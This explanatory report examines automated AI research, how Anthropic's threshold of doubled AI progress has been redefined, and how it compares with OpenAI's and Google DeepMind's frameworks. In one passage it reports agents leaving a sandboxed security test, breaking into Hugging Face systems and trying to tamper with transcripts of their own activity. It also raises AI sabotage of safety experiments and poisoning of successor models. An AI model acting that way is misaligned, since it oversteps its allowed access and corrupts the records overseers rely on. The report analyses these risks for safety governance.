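# Automated AI research and the threshold of two years of progress in one

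## What is automated AI research, and why does its speed matter?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work that makes AI systems more capable. That work, AI research and development, includes everything from a researcher's first idea to the months-long computation that produces a finished model. People did nearly all of it until a few years ago, but the companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now give a growing share of it to their models. If the models get better at this work, the next generation may arrive sooner. The companies' safety policies already address this possibility. Anthropic, for example, considers it a serious danger if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic against that threshold.

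### From an idea to a finished model

AI laboratories make a language model through a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Much of a laboratory's research aims to make that run produce a better model.

Researchers first have to choose what to try. They might suspect, for example, that a model would learn mathematics faster if it saw easy problems before hard ones. The chips needed to test an idea are expensive, so teams argue over which ideas to test. Then someone writes the code to make the change, order the dataset by difficulty, and test for a difference with enough sensitivity to detect one. Trying an unproven idea on the full-size model would risk too much money, so the team trains small models of several sizes, with and without the change, and checks whether the advantage holds as the models grow. Interpreting the results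 takes judgement, because an apparent gain may come from a bug or luck, and a real one may vanish at larger scale. The ideas that survive go into the final training run along with other teams' findings, and engineers monitor that run for crashes and signs of unsafe behaviour.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account and warns that a failure at any point can hold up the whole process. OpenAI classified its researchers' use of AI using six phases borrowed from the research institute Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, divides the work into only two roles. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and allocate compute, while research engineers write code, fix bugs, build datasets and keep experiments running. AI systems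 proved most useful for engineering work first, especially coding.

AI can do more or less of any of these steps, and a useful way to judge how much is by who supplies the goal and who supplies the method. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares these degrees to stages of a career. A new employee is given a broken button to fix. A more experienced one is given a vague complaint, such as a network that slows down under load, and works out how to investigate it. The most senior people decide what the team should build next.

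When AI assists, a researcher asks for a piece of code, reads it, corrects it and directs each step. When AI carries out a step under direction, the person states the goal, and the model writes the code, runs it, fixes what breaks and returns a result. OpenAI uses the term "research intern" for a system at this level, one that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Under full automation, AI systems choose the ideas, allocate the chips and train their successor without a person stating the goal. Short of full automation, the categories overlap, and Toner and colleagues decline to separate help from replacement because real workflows mix the two.

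The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster the work goes. If researchers spend a third of their time writing code and AI does all of it instantly, they finish projects one and a half times as fast. The models may still improve at close to the old pace, because experiments have to wait for the same chips. So there are three quantities to distinguish: the share of the work that AI does, the *uplift* (how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it), and the rate at which capabilities advance.

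### Labour, compute and effective compute

The three main inputs to AI progress are researchers' labour, *experiment compute* and *training compute*. *Compute* is the amount of calculation that a laboratory can buy. Laboratories use experiment compute to test research ideas and training compute to train the model itself.

Automation adds another use for the chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) divides a company's research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. An AI researcher is a program on a chip, so a laboratory can turn compute into labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) writes the amount of AI labour as the compute devoted to it multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, so doubling that efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice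 as many AI researchers. But a chip that is running an AI researcher is not running an experiment, so the laboratory has to balance the two uses.

What does all this effort produce? Much of it takes the form of *compute multipliers*, improvements in method that give the same capability for less training compute. An invented example shows how they add up. A laboratory trains a model with 100 units of compute. One team then finds a better way to order the data, which gives an equally capable model for 50 units, a multiplier of 2. Another team changes the model's internal design and cuts the requirement by a further third, a multiplier of 1.5. If the two gains do not overlap, together they make a multiplier of 3. The laboratory can now reproduce the old model for about 33 units. More likely it will spend 100 units again and get a model that would have needed 300 under the old methods. Those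 300 units are its *effective compute*:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots$$

where each $m$ is a compute multiplier. If the laboratory also quadruples its training compute to 400 units, effective compute rises to 1,200. Of that twelvefold gain, a factor of four came from spending and a factor of three from research. Faster research brings the multipliers sooner. It does not by itself add any chips.

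The measure has two weaknesses. First, it requires a way to judge whether models are "equally capable". Toner and colleagues mention training loss, a score of how badly a model predicts its training data, but this is only loosely related to what the model can do for users. Second, there is no sensible multiplier for a new kind of training that produces an ability the old methods would not have reached at any affordable scale.

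### The feedback loop

A more capable model does more of the research and does it better, so the laboratory finds compute multipliers sooner. The next training run then produces a stronger model than it otherwise would have, and perhaps one that needs fewer chips to do the same work. With that model, the laboratory has a larger and more skilled AI workforce, which starts developing the next one.

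Similar loops have long existed in chip design, where better chips run the software that engineers use to design still better ones. Chan and colleagues, a group of more than twenty that includes academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, see the difference in how much of the work AI might take over. While people do half of the research, a better model speeds up only the other half. As the human share shrinks, each improvement speeds up more of the process. The software loop is also faster, because a laboratory can use a new model almost at once, whereas factories have to produce a better chip before anyone can use it.

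Anthropic uses *recursive self-improvement* for the most advanced stage of this development, where AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work. It wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point. Ord applies the term to the loop at any strength, including the stage at which people still do almost all the work. A claim that recursive self-improvement "has begun" can therefore mean anything from slight to nearly complete automation, depending on who makes it.

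The British mathematician I. J. Good first stated the idea clearly in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. In a passage quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*, he added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that all this would happen in the twentieth century.

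The end of Good's argument is weaker than its start. Even for a machine that designs better than any person, each improvement may be harder than the one before, in which case the gains shrink from round to round. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how fast good ideas run out and how much compute it takes to test them. Good also assumed more than the argument needs, since the loop can start with a system that is good at AI research and mediocre at much else. Some of the observers Toner and colleagues describe see no real loop and compare AI coding tools to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which also made programmers faster but did not lead to an intelligence explosion.

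### Why a faster pace is a danger in itself

Rapid AI progress can be a catastrophic risk because most defences against AI's other dangers move at human speed and may not keep up. The danger is less direct than that of helping someone build a biological weapon, since a shorter interval between two models doesn't hurt anyone by itself.

Chan and colleagues see the mismatch most clearly in biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus then copies itself and spreads unaided, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, distributed and injected into one person at a time. Defenders may fare better in computer security, where attack and defence both consist largely of software and could speed up together. Law and government are slow almost by design. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares their encounter with AI to the meeting between Tolkien's hobbits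 and Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. Even where AI speeds up everything, it most speeds up work that needs no factories, trials or votes, and many safeguards need all three.

Testing suffers in a similar way. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and outside evaluators need two months to test each one. If progress doubles in speed, the company can release a model every three months, which leaves evaluators only one month between finishing one model and receiving the next. Or it can keep releasing every six months and make each step twice as large. Ord worries that these larger steps would cost society the chance to learn from the harm done by models of intermediate capability. Evaluators can't speed up that learning, because it takes months of real use to find out how criminals use a model.

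AI already produces some of the evidence people use to judge whether a model is safe. Toner and colleagues describe the wide use of language models to judge other models' outputs, including in safety training. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the company's code, and a Claude judge decides whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. Such a judge may share the blind spots of the model it judges. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would be worse. The essay *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that AI systems could sabotage safety experiments or poison the training of later models, and Ord adds that a single such system could corrupt every successor.

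An incident in July 2026 gives that worry some support. A group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be taking a security test in isolation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues note that the agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. The incident does not show that AI systems would corrupt their successors, but investigators rely on records like these transcripts. This danger comes from automation and would exist in a slow laboratory too. Speed makes it worse because people have less time to check anything by hand, and a company that pauses to check falls behind competitors that don't.

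Faster research also widens the gap between competitors. A rival six months behind the leader lacks half a year of progress. If the leader's pace doubles and the rival follows the same path, still six months behind, it lacks what used to be a full year of progress. Chan and colleagues fear that a state's modest lead in military research could become decisive, and that the mere prospect might tempt a rival to strike first. Toner and colleagues point to a gap within a single country, between the models a company uses internally and those the public has seen. Research could accelerate a great deal inside a company before anyone outside noticed. But methods leak and competitors copy them, and a lead that others can copy within months may never become decisive.

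### The case for speed

Faster AI research would also bring most of the hoped-for benefits of AI sooner. Chan and colleagues warn about an intelligence explosion, but think it could bring forward medical cures and new technologies by years or decades. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. More of these researchers might work on the problem of control than any company could hire. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI, though he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The idea that safety might require building advanced AI quickly is as old as the field. Good opened his article by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent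 machine.

The physical world would slow the benefits down. As Anthropic concedes, even a very intelligent AI couldn't immediately learn what a drug does over decades of use. Toner and colleagues report a deeper disagreement among experts at the workshop. Some found it self-evident that an AI capable of automating AI research would be good at most other things, while others expected it to need costly new data and much trial and error in each new field. If the second group is right, medical gains will take longer, but society will also have more time before the most powerful systems act outside the laboratory.

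Safety research poses a different difficulty because its results can be harder to check. An automated researcher can time a program to confirm that it runs faster, but it has no comparable way to confirm that a model has no hidden goal. Automation may therefore well speed up capabilities research more than safety research. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume safety will keep pace, and that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, propose instead building AI to do research with people, from the first idea to the experiment, and deliberately keeping people involved. That would preserve some oversight if companies were willing to accept any resulting slowdown, but Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards automating as fast as they can, even if they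 dislike the effects.

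## What exactly does "two years of progress in one year" mean?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document on how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models, lists several *capability thresholds*, levels of ability or effect that call for stronger safeguards. Since October 2024, Anthropic has based its threshold for automated AI research on the idea of two years of progress in one, but it has changed what it counts as progress and which past period it compares the present with. The wording also matters outside the company. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

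### From 35 times a year to 1,000 times

The first edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, but none for AI research. A year later, Anthropic decided that autonomous replication, at the level it had first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards, and version 2.0 kept it only as a prompt for further testing. Version 2.0 also introduced the threshold for AI research. A model could cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

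"Effective scaling" here means growth in effective compute, the measure that combines training compute with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated how fast the effective compute of the world's most capable model had grown in an average year between early 2018 and early 2024. The estimate has three factors:

$$4.2 \times 2.8 \times 3 \approx 35$$

The 4.2 is the yearly growth in the compute that developers spend on training leading models, and the 2.8 is the yearly gain from more efficient algorithms. Anthropic took both from research by Epoch AI. The 3 is the yearly gain from enhancements made after the main training run, such as further training on particular skills or better tools for the model to use. Two average years multiply effective compute by 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. A thousandfold gain in a single year, observed or projected, would meet the threshold.

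Rounding to 1,000 matters little, since at 35 times a year a thousandfold gain takes 1.94 years. The factor of 3 adds more uncertainty to the figure, because Anthropic labels it an informal estimate. Two years of progress would come to about 550 times if the factor were 2, and nearly 3,500 times if it were 5. In a passage about when to test new models in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic also admits that it has no precise metric for the effect of such enhancements and counts them in calendar time instead.

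### From effective compute to "aggregate capabilities"

In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in March 2025, Anthropic made the two ways of crossing the line separate thresholds with separate safeguards. AI R&D-4 was the automation of entry-level research, and AI R&D-5 was the dramatic acceleration. The split makes sense because one can happen without the other. A model might do all of a junior researcher's work while the laboratory speeds up only a little, since senior people still choose the experiments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept both thresholds.

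The lower threshold soon became hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy updates that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but that ruling this threshold out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it liked. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a single threshold for automated research, which a model reaches if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The new threshold no longer mentions the entry-level researcher, the figures of 35 and 1,000, or what to measure.

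The threshold did not originally specify a unit of progress, so it could mean either that capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. After readers pointed out the ambiguity, Anthropic chose the first meaning. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) requires double the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities". In a footnote, the company explicitly rejects the reading about researchers' productivity because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its results.

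Anthropic called the April revision a clarification that did not significantly change the substance in its update log, but it conceded in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the revision made "some substantive changes" to the threshold. The revision removed the reference to 2018–2024 and instead compared the pace of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research. It also brought back a test of whether models could replace people, but the test now covered Anthropic's entire research staff instead of one junior researcher.

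Two further revisions in April and May 2026 changed other parts of the policy. Version 3.4, the latest, took effect on 8 July 2026 and added another comparison.

| Version | What counts as progress | What Anthropic compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Effective compute of the world's most capable model | The average year from early 2018 to early 2024 |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "AI progress", with no unit | The years 2018–2024 |
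| 3.1 to 3.3 (April to May 2026) | Aggregate capabilities | The rate expected without significant AI contributions |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Aggregate capabilities | The rate expected without significant AI contributions, and also the fastest extended rate observed without them |

### The current definition, clause by clause

Under version 3.4 there are again two ways to cross the line, full substitution and dramatic acceleration, and either is enough.

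Full substitution means that Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If the staff cost a billion dollars a year, for example, models that could do the same work for five billion would count. The test is about capability, so Anthropic could meet the threshold without dismissing anyone. But it is very demanding because the models must be able to do the entire job. If they did 95% of the work but could not choose a good research direction, Anthropic would not have met the threshold this way, however much faster its research had become. METR (2026) raised a related objection to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, arguing that the company had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

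The test for dramatic acceleration has two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, and it must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering.

**"Observe or expect".** Anthropic can observe a doubling only in models that already exist. The word "expect" allows it to meet the threshold earlier, based on a forecast, which is useful because strong safeguards take time to build. But Anthropic does not specify how far ahead the forecast may reach or how confident it must be. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic had dated a system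 card, a safety report on a single model, just one day earlier. In that card, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, which is compatible with the filing under the definition.

The pace of progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has observed over an extended period without such contributions. In effect, the higher of these two rates is the one that must be doubled.

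Suppose models used to gain 15 points a year on an invented index. Good ideas then become scarcer, so researchers without AI would now gain only 7 points a year, but with AI's help they still gain 15. This would have met the condition about pace in April's version 3.1, because 15 is more than twice 7. It does not meet the condition in version 3.4, because 15 points a year is no faster than before, and the bar is 30. The comparison can also work the other way. If a company has bought so many chips that it would gain 20 points a year even without AI, the bar rises to 40.

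Anthropic made the July change to settle the case where the pace of progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. Under the current wording, a laboratory could owe more than half of its progress to AI and still not have reached the threshold. The company argues that if other factors keep cancelling AI's contribution, there could be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. That is reasonable as long as the two stay in balance. But AI's contribution may keep growing after the other factors have stopped getting worse, and then the pace would rise.

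**"Extended" progress** must span at least three model generations, according to a footnote. This minimum applies to the earlier period that Anthropic uses for comparison, so one lucky release cannot raise the threshold by itself. Anthropic sets no minimum for the doubled pace, so it could in principle declare a dramatic acceleration after fewer models, when luck matters more. It also doesn't define a generation, which could mean a new large training run or just a new version number.

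Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation caused the doubling, at least partly. A doubling that came entirely from more chips, more staff or better general productivity would not count, because such a speed-up does not feed on itself in the same way. The July revision also made this part of the test stricter. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", while version 3.4 requires that greater acceleration seem likely. A company could therefore be confident that AI had doubled its pace and still deny crossing the threshold, if it thought the gain would not lead to further acceleration.

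Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so Anthropic has to estimate that rate. Knowing it exactly would largely settle the question of cause, because any progress above it would be AI's contribution. Since Anthropic cannot confirm its estimate directly, the attribution clause serves as a second check.

### Why double the rate means 81 and not 18

Improvements in effective compute multiply from year to year, so two years of progress is much more than twice one year's progress. In an example from Anthropic, training compute triples in a baseline year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which multiplies effective compute by 9. A second such year multiplies it by 9 again, so two years of progress in one year means an 81-fold gain.

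It is tempting to double the 9 and get 18, but that doubles the size of the gain and not its speed. At the baseline rate, an 18-fold gain takes about 1.3 years. A laboratory that achieved it in one year would be moving only 1.3 times as fast as before. In general, if effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ in a baseline year and by a factor of $G$ in the present year, then

$$\text{acceleration factor} = \frac{\ln G}{\ln g}$$

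where the *acceleration factor* is the present rate of progress divided by the baseline rate. With $g = 9$, a $G$ of 81 gives exactly 2.

If AI does nothing to speed up the purchase of chips in this example, training compute still grows by a factor of 3 a year, so algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in that year to reach 81. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Doubling the overall pace therefore requires tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement. With the older estimate of 35 times a year, of which compute contributed a factor of 4.2, everything apart from compute would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast. The research effort required may not rise by the same factor, since twice the effort rarely yields twice the improvements.

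### What is the unit of progress?

The arithmetic works because effective compute is a quantity that one can multiply, unlike "aggregate capabilities". Anthropic does not define that phrase, and it offers the calculation with 9 and 81 only as an example. Anyone applying the test therefore has to choose a measure, and different measures can give different answers about the same models.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon rises from 1 hour to 4 hours in one year and to 16 hours in the next, progress is steady at two doublings a year. But the gain in hours jumps from 3 to 12, so by that measure the pace has quadrupled, and it will quadruple again every year if the trend continues. On an exam scored out of 100, by contrast, a model that goes from 50 to 75 and then to 87 seems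 to be slowing down, even if it roughly halves its errors each year.

Measuring progress in years would avoid the problem only if new models repeated gains made in the baseline period. Anthropic seems to intend this measure when it explains a doubled rate as the progress "one would see in two years at baseline". A company that took one year to repeat what had once taken two would have doubled its pace on any sensible scale. But the newest models score higher than any model did in the baseline period, so estimating how long their gains would have taken at the old rate requires extending the old trend. Extending it as a straight line in hours gives a very different answer from extending it as a straight line in doublings.

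In actual data, too, whether progress appears to speed up depends on the measure. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability for signs that progress had sped up since 2023. It found strong evidence in three of them: the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks into one score per model), the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. It did not find such evidence in the fourth. Several different curves fitted each measure well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely.

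The most natural unit of progress is probably an index such as Epoch's, and METR used Anthropic's internal version of it for its assessment. No single test can dominate an index, but it measures only what its tests cover. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. If models improve quickly at programming and mathematics and slowly at everything else, it is unclear how much their overall capabilities have improved.

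The meaning also depends on whose capabilities are counted. Version 2.0 referred to the world's most capable model. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes about AI progress in general but compares it with the fastest rate "we've observed", and METR measured Anthropic's own models. A company's own pace can double because it is catching up with a competitor, while the world's best model improves no faster than before. If a leading company doubled its pace in private, a count of public models would not show it.

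### How the baseline can decide the result

Even with an agreed unit, the acceleration factor depends on the *baseline rate*, the rate of progress before AI contributed much to AI research. The factor is the current rate divided by the baseline rate. If models now gain 30 points a year on some index, a baseline of 15 points a year gives a factor of 2, while a baseline of 18 gives a factor under 1.7.

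Every candidate for the baseline period has a defect. Until April 2026, Anthropic used 2018–2024, when AI contributed little to research but laboratories trained far smaller models in different ways. A more recent period is easier to compare with the present, but researchers were already using AI to write code by then. If that sped up their work, the baseline would be too high and the acceleration would look smaller than it is.

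METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the result on Anthropic's index as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval ranges from a modest speed-up to one far above the threshold of two. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with those years. The result also depends on which models are included. One of Anthropic's system cards gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released.

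A change in how laboratories train models can distort the baseline even more. Epoch AI found that two separate trends best described its data, one for ordinary language models and one, roughly two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Someone who took the ordinary models as the baseline could conclude that the pace had already doubled when reasoning models arrived, though the attribution clause should prevent Anthropic from counting that as a crossing if people, not AI systems, were responsible for the new method. Someone who took the early reasoning models as the baseline would set a much higher bar. The three-generation requirement does not settle which baseline is right, because both trends could be long enough to qualify.

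The comparison with an expected rate has no fixed period, so Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would be moving today, with its present staff and chips, if AI contributed little. Two careful people could easily differ by a third on that estimate, which is enough to turn a factor of 2 into 1.5.

### Why Anthropic measures the pace, and what critics object to

When Anthropic added the threshold in 2024, it gave two reasons. AI might advance too quickly and unpredictably for Anthropic to evaluate new risks in time, and automating AI research might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. The current threshold still nominally covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. Anthropic evaluates only AI research for now, because it suits the strengths of current AI systems and is easier to assess than other fields. Anthropic also argues that faster AI progress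 alone could very quickly lead to all the other dangers in its policy.

These reasons favour measuring the pace of progress rather than AI's share of the work or the uplift it gives researchers, since only the pace shows whether dangerous abilities are arriving sooner. Measuring pace also does not require guessing in advance which ability will matter most, as testing particular skills would. However, the evidence comes late and is hard to interpret.

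Anthropic acknowledges much of this. In July 2026 it wrote that the threshold should capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" but had proven difficult to turn into a workable test. It has also long defended some vagueness as deliberate, arguing when it dropped fixed tests in 2024 that tests written in advance may miss new risks or trigger too early. That is a fair reason to stay flexible about evidence, but a weaker reason to leave the unit and the baseline undefined, since Anthropic could define both and still consider any evidence it wanted.

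The vagueness has already led people who know the evidence well to disagree. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the dramatic acceleration seemed to have happened already. Days later, Anthropic based its own determination on expected progress instead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls an "early warning threshold".

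The other objection is that, under the policy, Anthropic decides when the threshold has been crossed and can also rewrite the threshold. In July it added a second comparison and a requirement that further acceleration seem likely, and both changes could only make the threshold harder to reach. They took effect a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. Anthropic had a coherent reason for the changes and announced them openly, but a developer that writes, amends and applies its own test will find it hard to convince outsiders that an inconvenient result did not influence the wording. A published index, a fixed baseline period and a stated number of models would leave less room for that suspicion. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

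## How do other developers define the same danger?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also treat faster AI research as a danger that calls for stronger safeguards, but they define the threshold differently. OpenAI sets its most serious level at five times the previous pace of progress, compared with Anthropic's doubling. OpenAI also has a lower level, based on how much AI helps its researchers. Google DeepMind does not currently specify a multiple.

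### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, covers three areas in which OpenAI thinks AI could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The areas are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and "AI self-improvement", which is the ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Until April 2025, OpenAI included self-improvement in a broader category, model autonomy, which also covered a model's ability to act alone for long periods or to copy itself. It separated self-improvement because a rapid acceleration could be hard to track, and its effects could be hard to predict and perhaps impossible to undo.

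Each area has a High and a Critical level. A model reaches High for self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This defines High by uplift, but OpenAI doesn't put a number on it. A good engineer might double the output of a researcher who spends most of the week writing code, but do little for one who is waiting for chips. OpenAI uses High as an early milestone. Self-improvement may be starting to accelerate by then, so OpenAI wants to have already made significant progress on the safety and security work it will need at Critical.

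OpenAI rates a model Critical if it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either a leading or a lagging indicator is enough. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of completing a step like the one from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models, in four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

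A fivefold pace is further from a doubling than it looks. In the earlier example of a laboratory whose effective compute grows ninefold in a baseline year, doubling the pace took three years of algorithmic progress in one. To reach five times the pace, the laboratory needs

$$9^5 = 59{,}049 = 3 \times 3^9$$

Training compute still supplies only one factor of 3, so algorithms have to supply the other nine factors of 3, or nine years of algorithmic progress in one year.

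The condition about duration delays the point at which a laboratory meets OpenAI's definition. At five times the old pace, a laboratory would have made 15 months of progress by then if "several months" means three, and two and a half years if it means six. OpenAI is also stricter than Anthropic about the cause. It requires the model to cause the improvement, whereas Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation substantially caused it.

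These definitions date from April 2025. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI promised to revise the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The changes so far seem to concern how OpenAI handles its models more than where it sets its thresholds. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or use. OpenAI still classifies new models as High or Critical, and the 2025 wording on self-improvement appears to remain in force.

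### Google DeepMind's two levels

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, defines two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level once developers have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable total cost.

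Google DeepMind used to define its acceleration level more precisely. In May 2024, it gave the example of tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025, it changed the example to doubling the pace of AI progress relative to 2020–2024. Both examples amount to the same speed-up in the laboratory described above. By September 2025, it had removed both the multiple and the comparison period. Anthropic similarly dropped its figures of 35 and 1,000 five months later. Vaguer wording leaves room for judgement when the evidence is messy, but an outsider can't tell whether Google would count a pace of 1.5 times the old one as "substantially" faster.

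The automation level resembles Anthropic's test of full substitution but has a tighter cost limit, since Anthropic would count models that cost up to five times as much as its staff. How much work the model must take over depends on what "any" means. If it means at least one team, a model that could replace only the engineers who write fast code for chips would qualify. If it means whichever team is chosen, the model would have to replace nearly all the teams.

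### One laboratory, seven lines

The three developers have seven lines between them, counting OpenAI's two indicators for Critical separately.

| Line | What it measures | Baseline | Multiple | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full substitution | Staff replaced: all research scientists and engineers | Cost of the staff | Up to 5 times the cost | None stated |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Pace of progress in aggregate capabilities | The rate expected without significant AI contributions, or the fastest extended rate observed without them, whichever is higher | 2 | None stated for the doubled pace |
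| OpenAI, High | Help given to researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | None; equivalent to one mid-career engineer each | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading) | Ability: a superhuman research scientist | Human researchers, by implication | None | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging) | Pace of generational improvements | Equivalent progress in 2024 | 5 | Several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | Historical rates | None; "substantially" faster | None stated |
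| Google DeepMind, automation | Staff replaced: any team that improves AI | Cost of the team | About the same cost | None stated |

A hypothetical laboratory's models have improved for a year at 2.5 times the pace of any earlier period. Every researcher works with AI systems that write code and run experiments, while people still choose research directions and allocate chips. AI caused most of the speed-up, and the laboratory expects further speed-up.

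Under Anthropic's definition this is a dramatic acceleration, though far from full substitution. It probably meets Google DeepMind's acceleration level too, since it exceeds the doubling that the company once gave as an example. It almost certainly meets OpenAI's High level, because AI that more than doubles the pace of progress presumably helps researchers at least as much as a good engineer would. It doesn't meet OpenAI's Critical level, since a generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 now takes eight, and OpenAI's example is four. At this pace, the laboratory could make five years of progress in two and still not reach Critical unless it also built a superhuman research agent.

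If the laboratory's speed came from a huge purchase of chips, it would cross none of the thresholds for pace, because all three developers require AI to have played a part. If AI could instead do every researcher's work equally well and at the same cost, but a shortage of chips kept progress at its old pace, the laboratory would cross both thresholds for replacing staff and none for pace. OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether the laboratory would then reach Critical. Research would be fully automated, which matches its description of the level, but OpenAI's leading indicator requires a superhuman agent, and this AI would only equal human scientists.

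### Where the developers say they stand

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) put all three models in that family below the High level for self-improvement. The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came closer. One OpenAI test gives a model 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a score of 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, which is still below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High.

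According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, does not. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at that level that it has deployed externally, so an unreleased model may have reached it earlier. One candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

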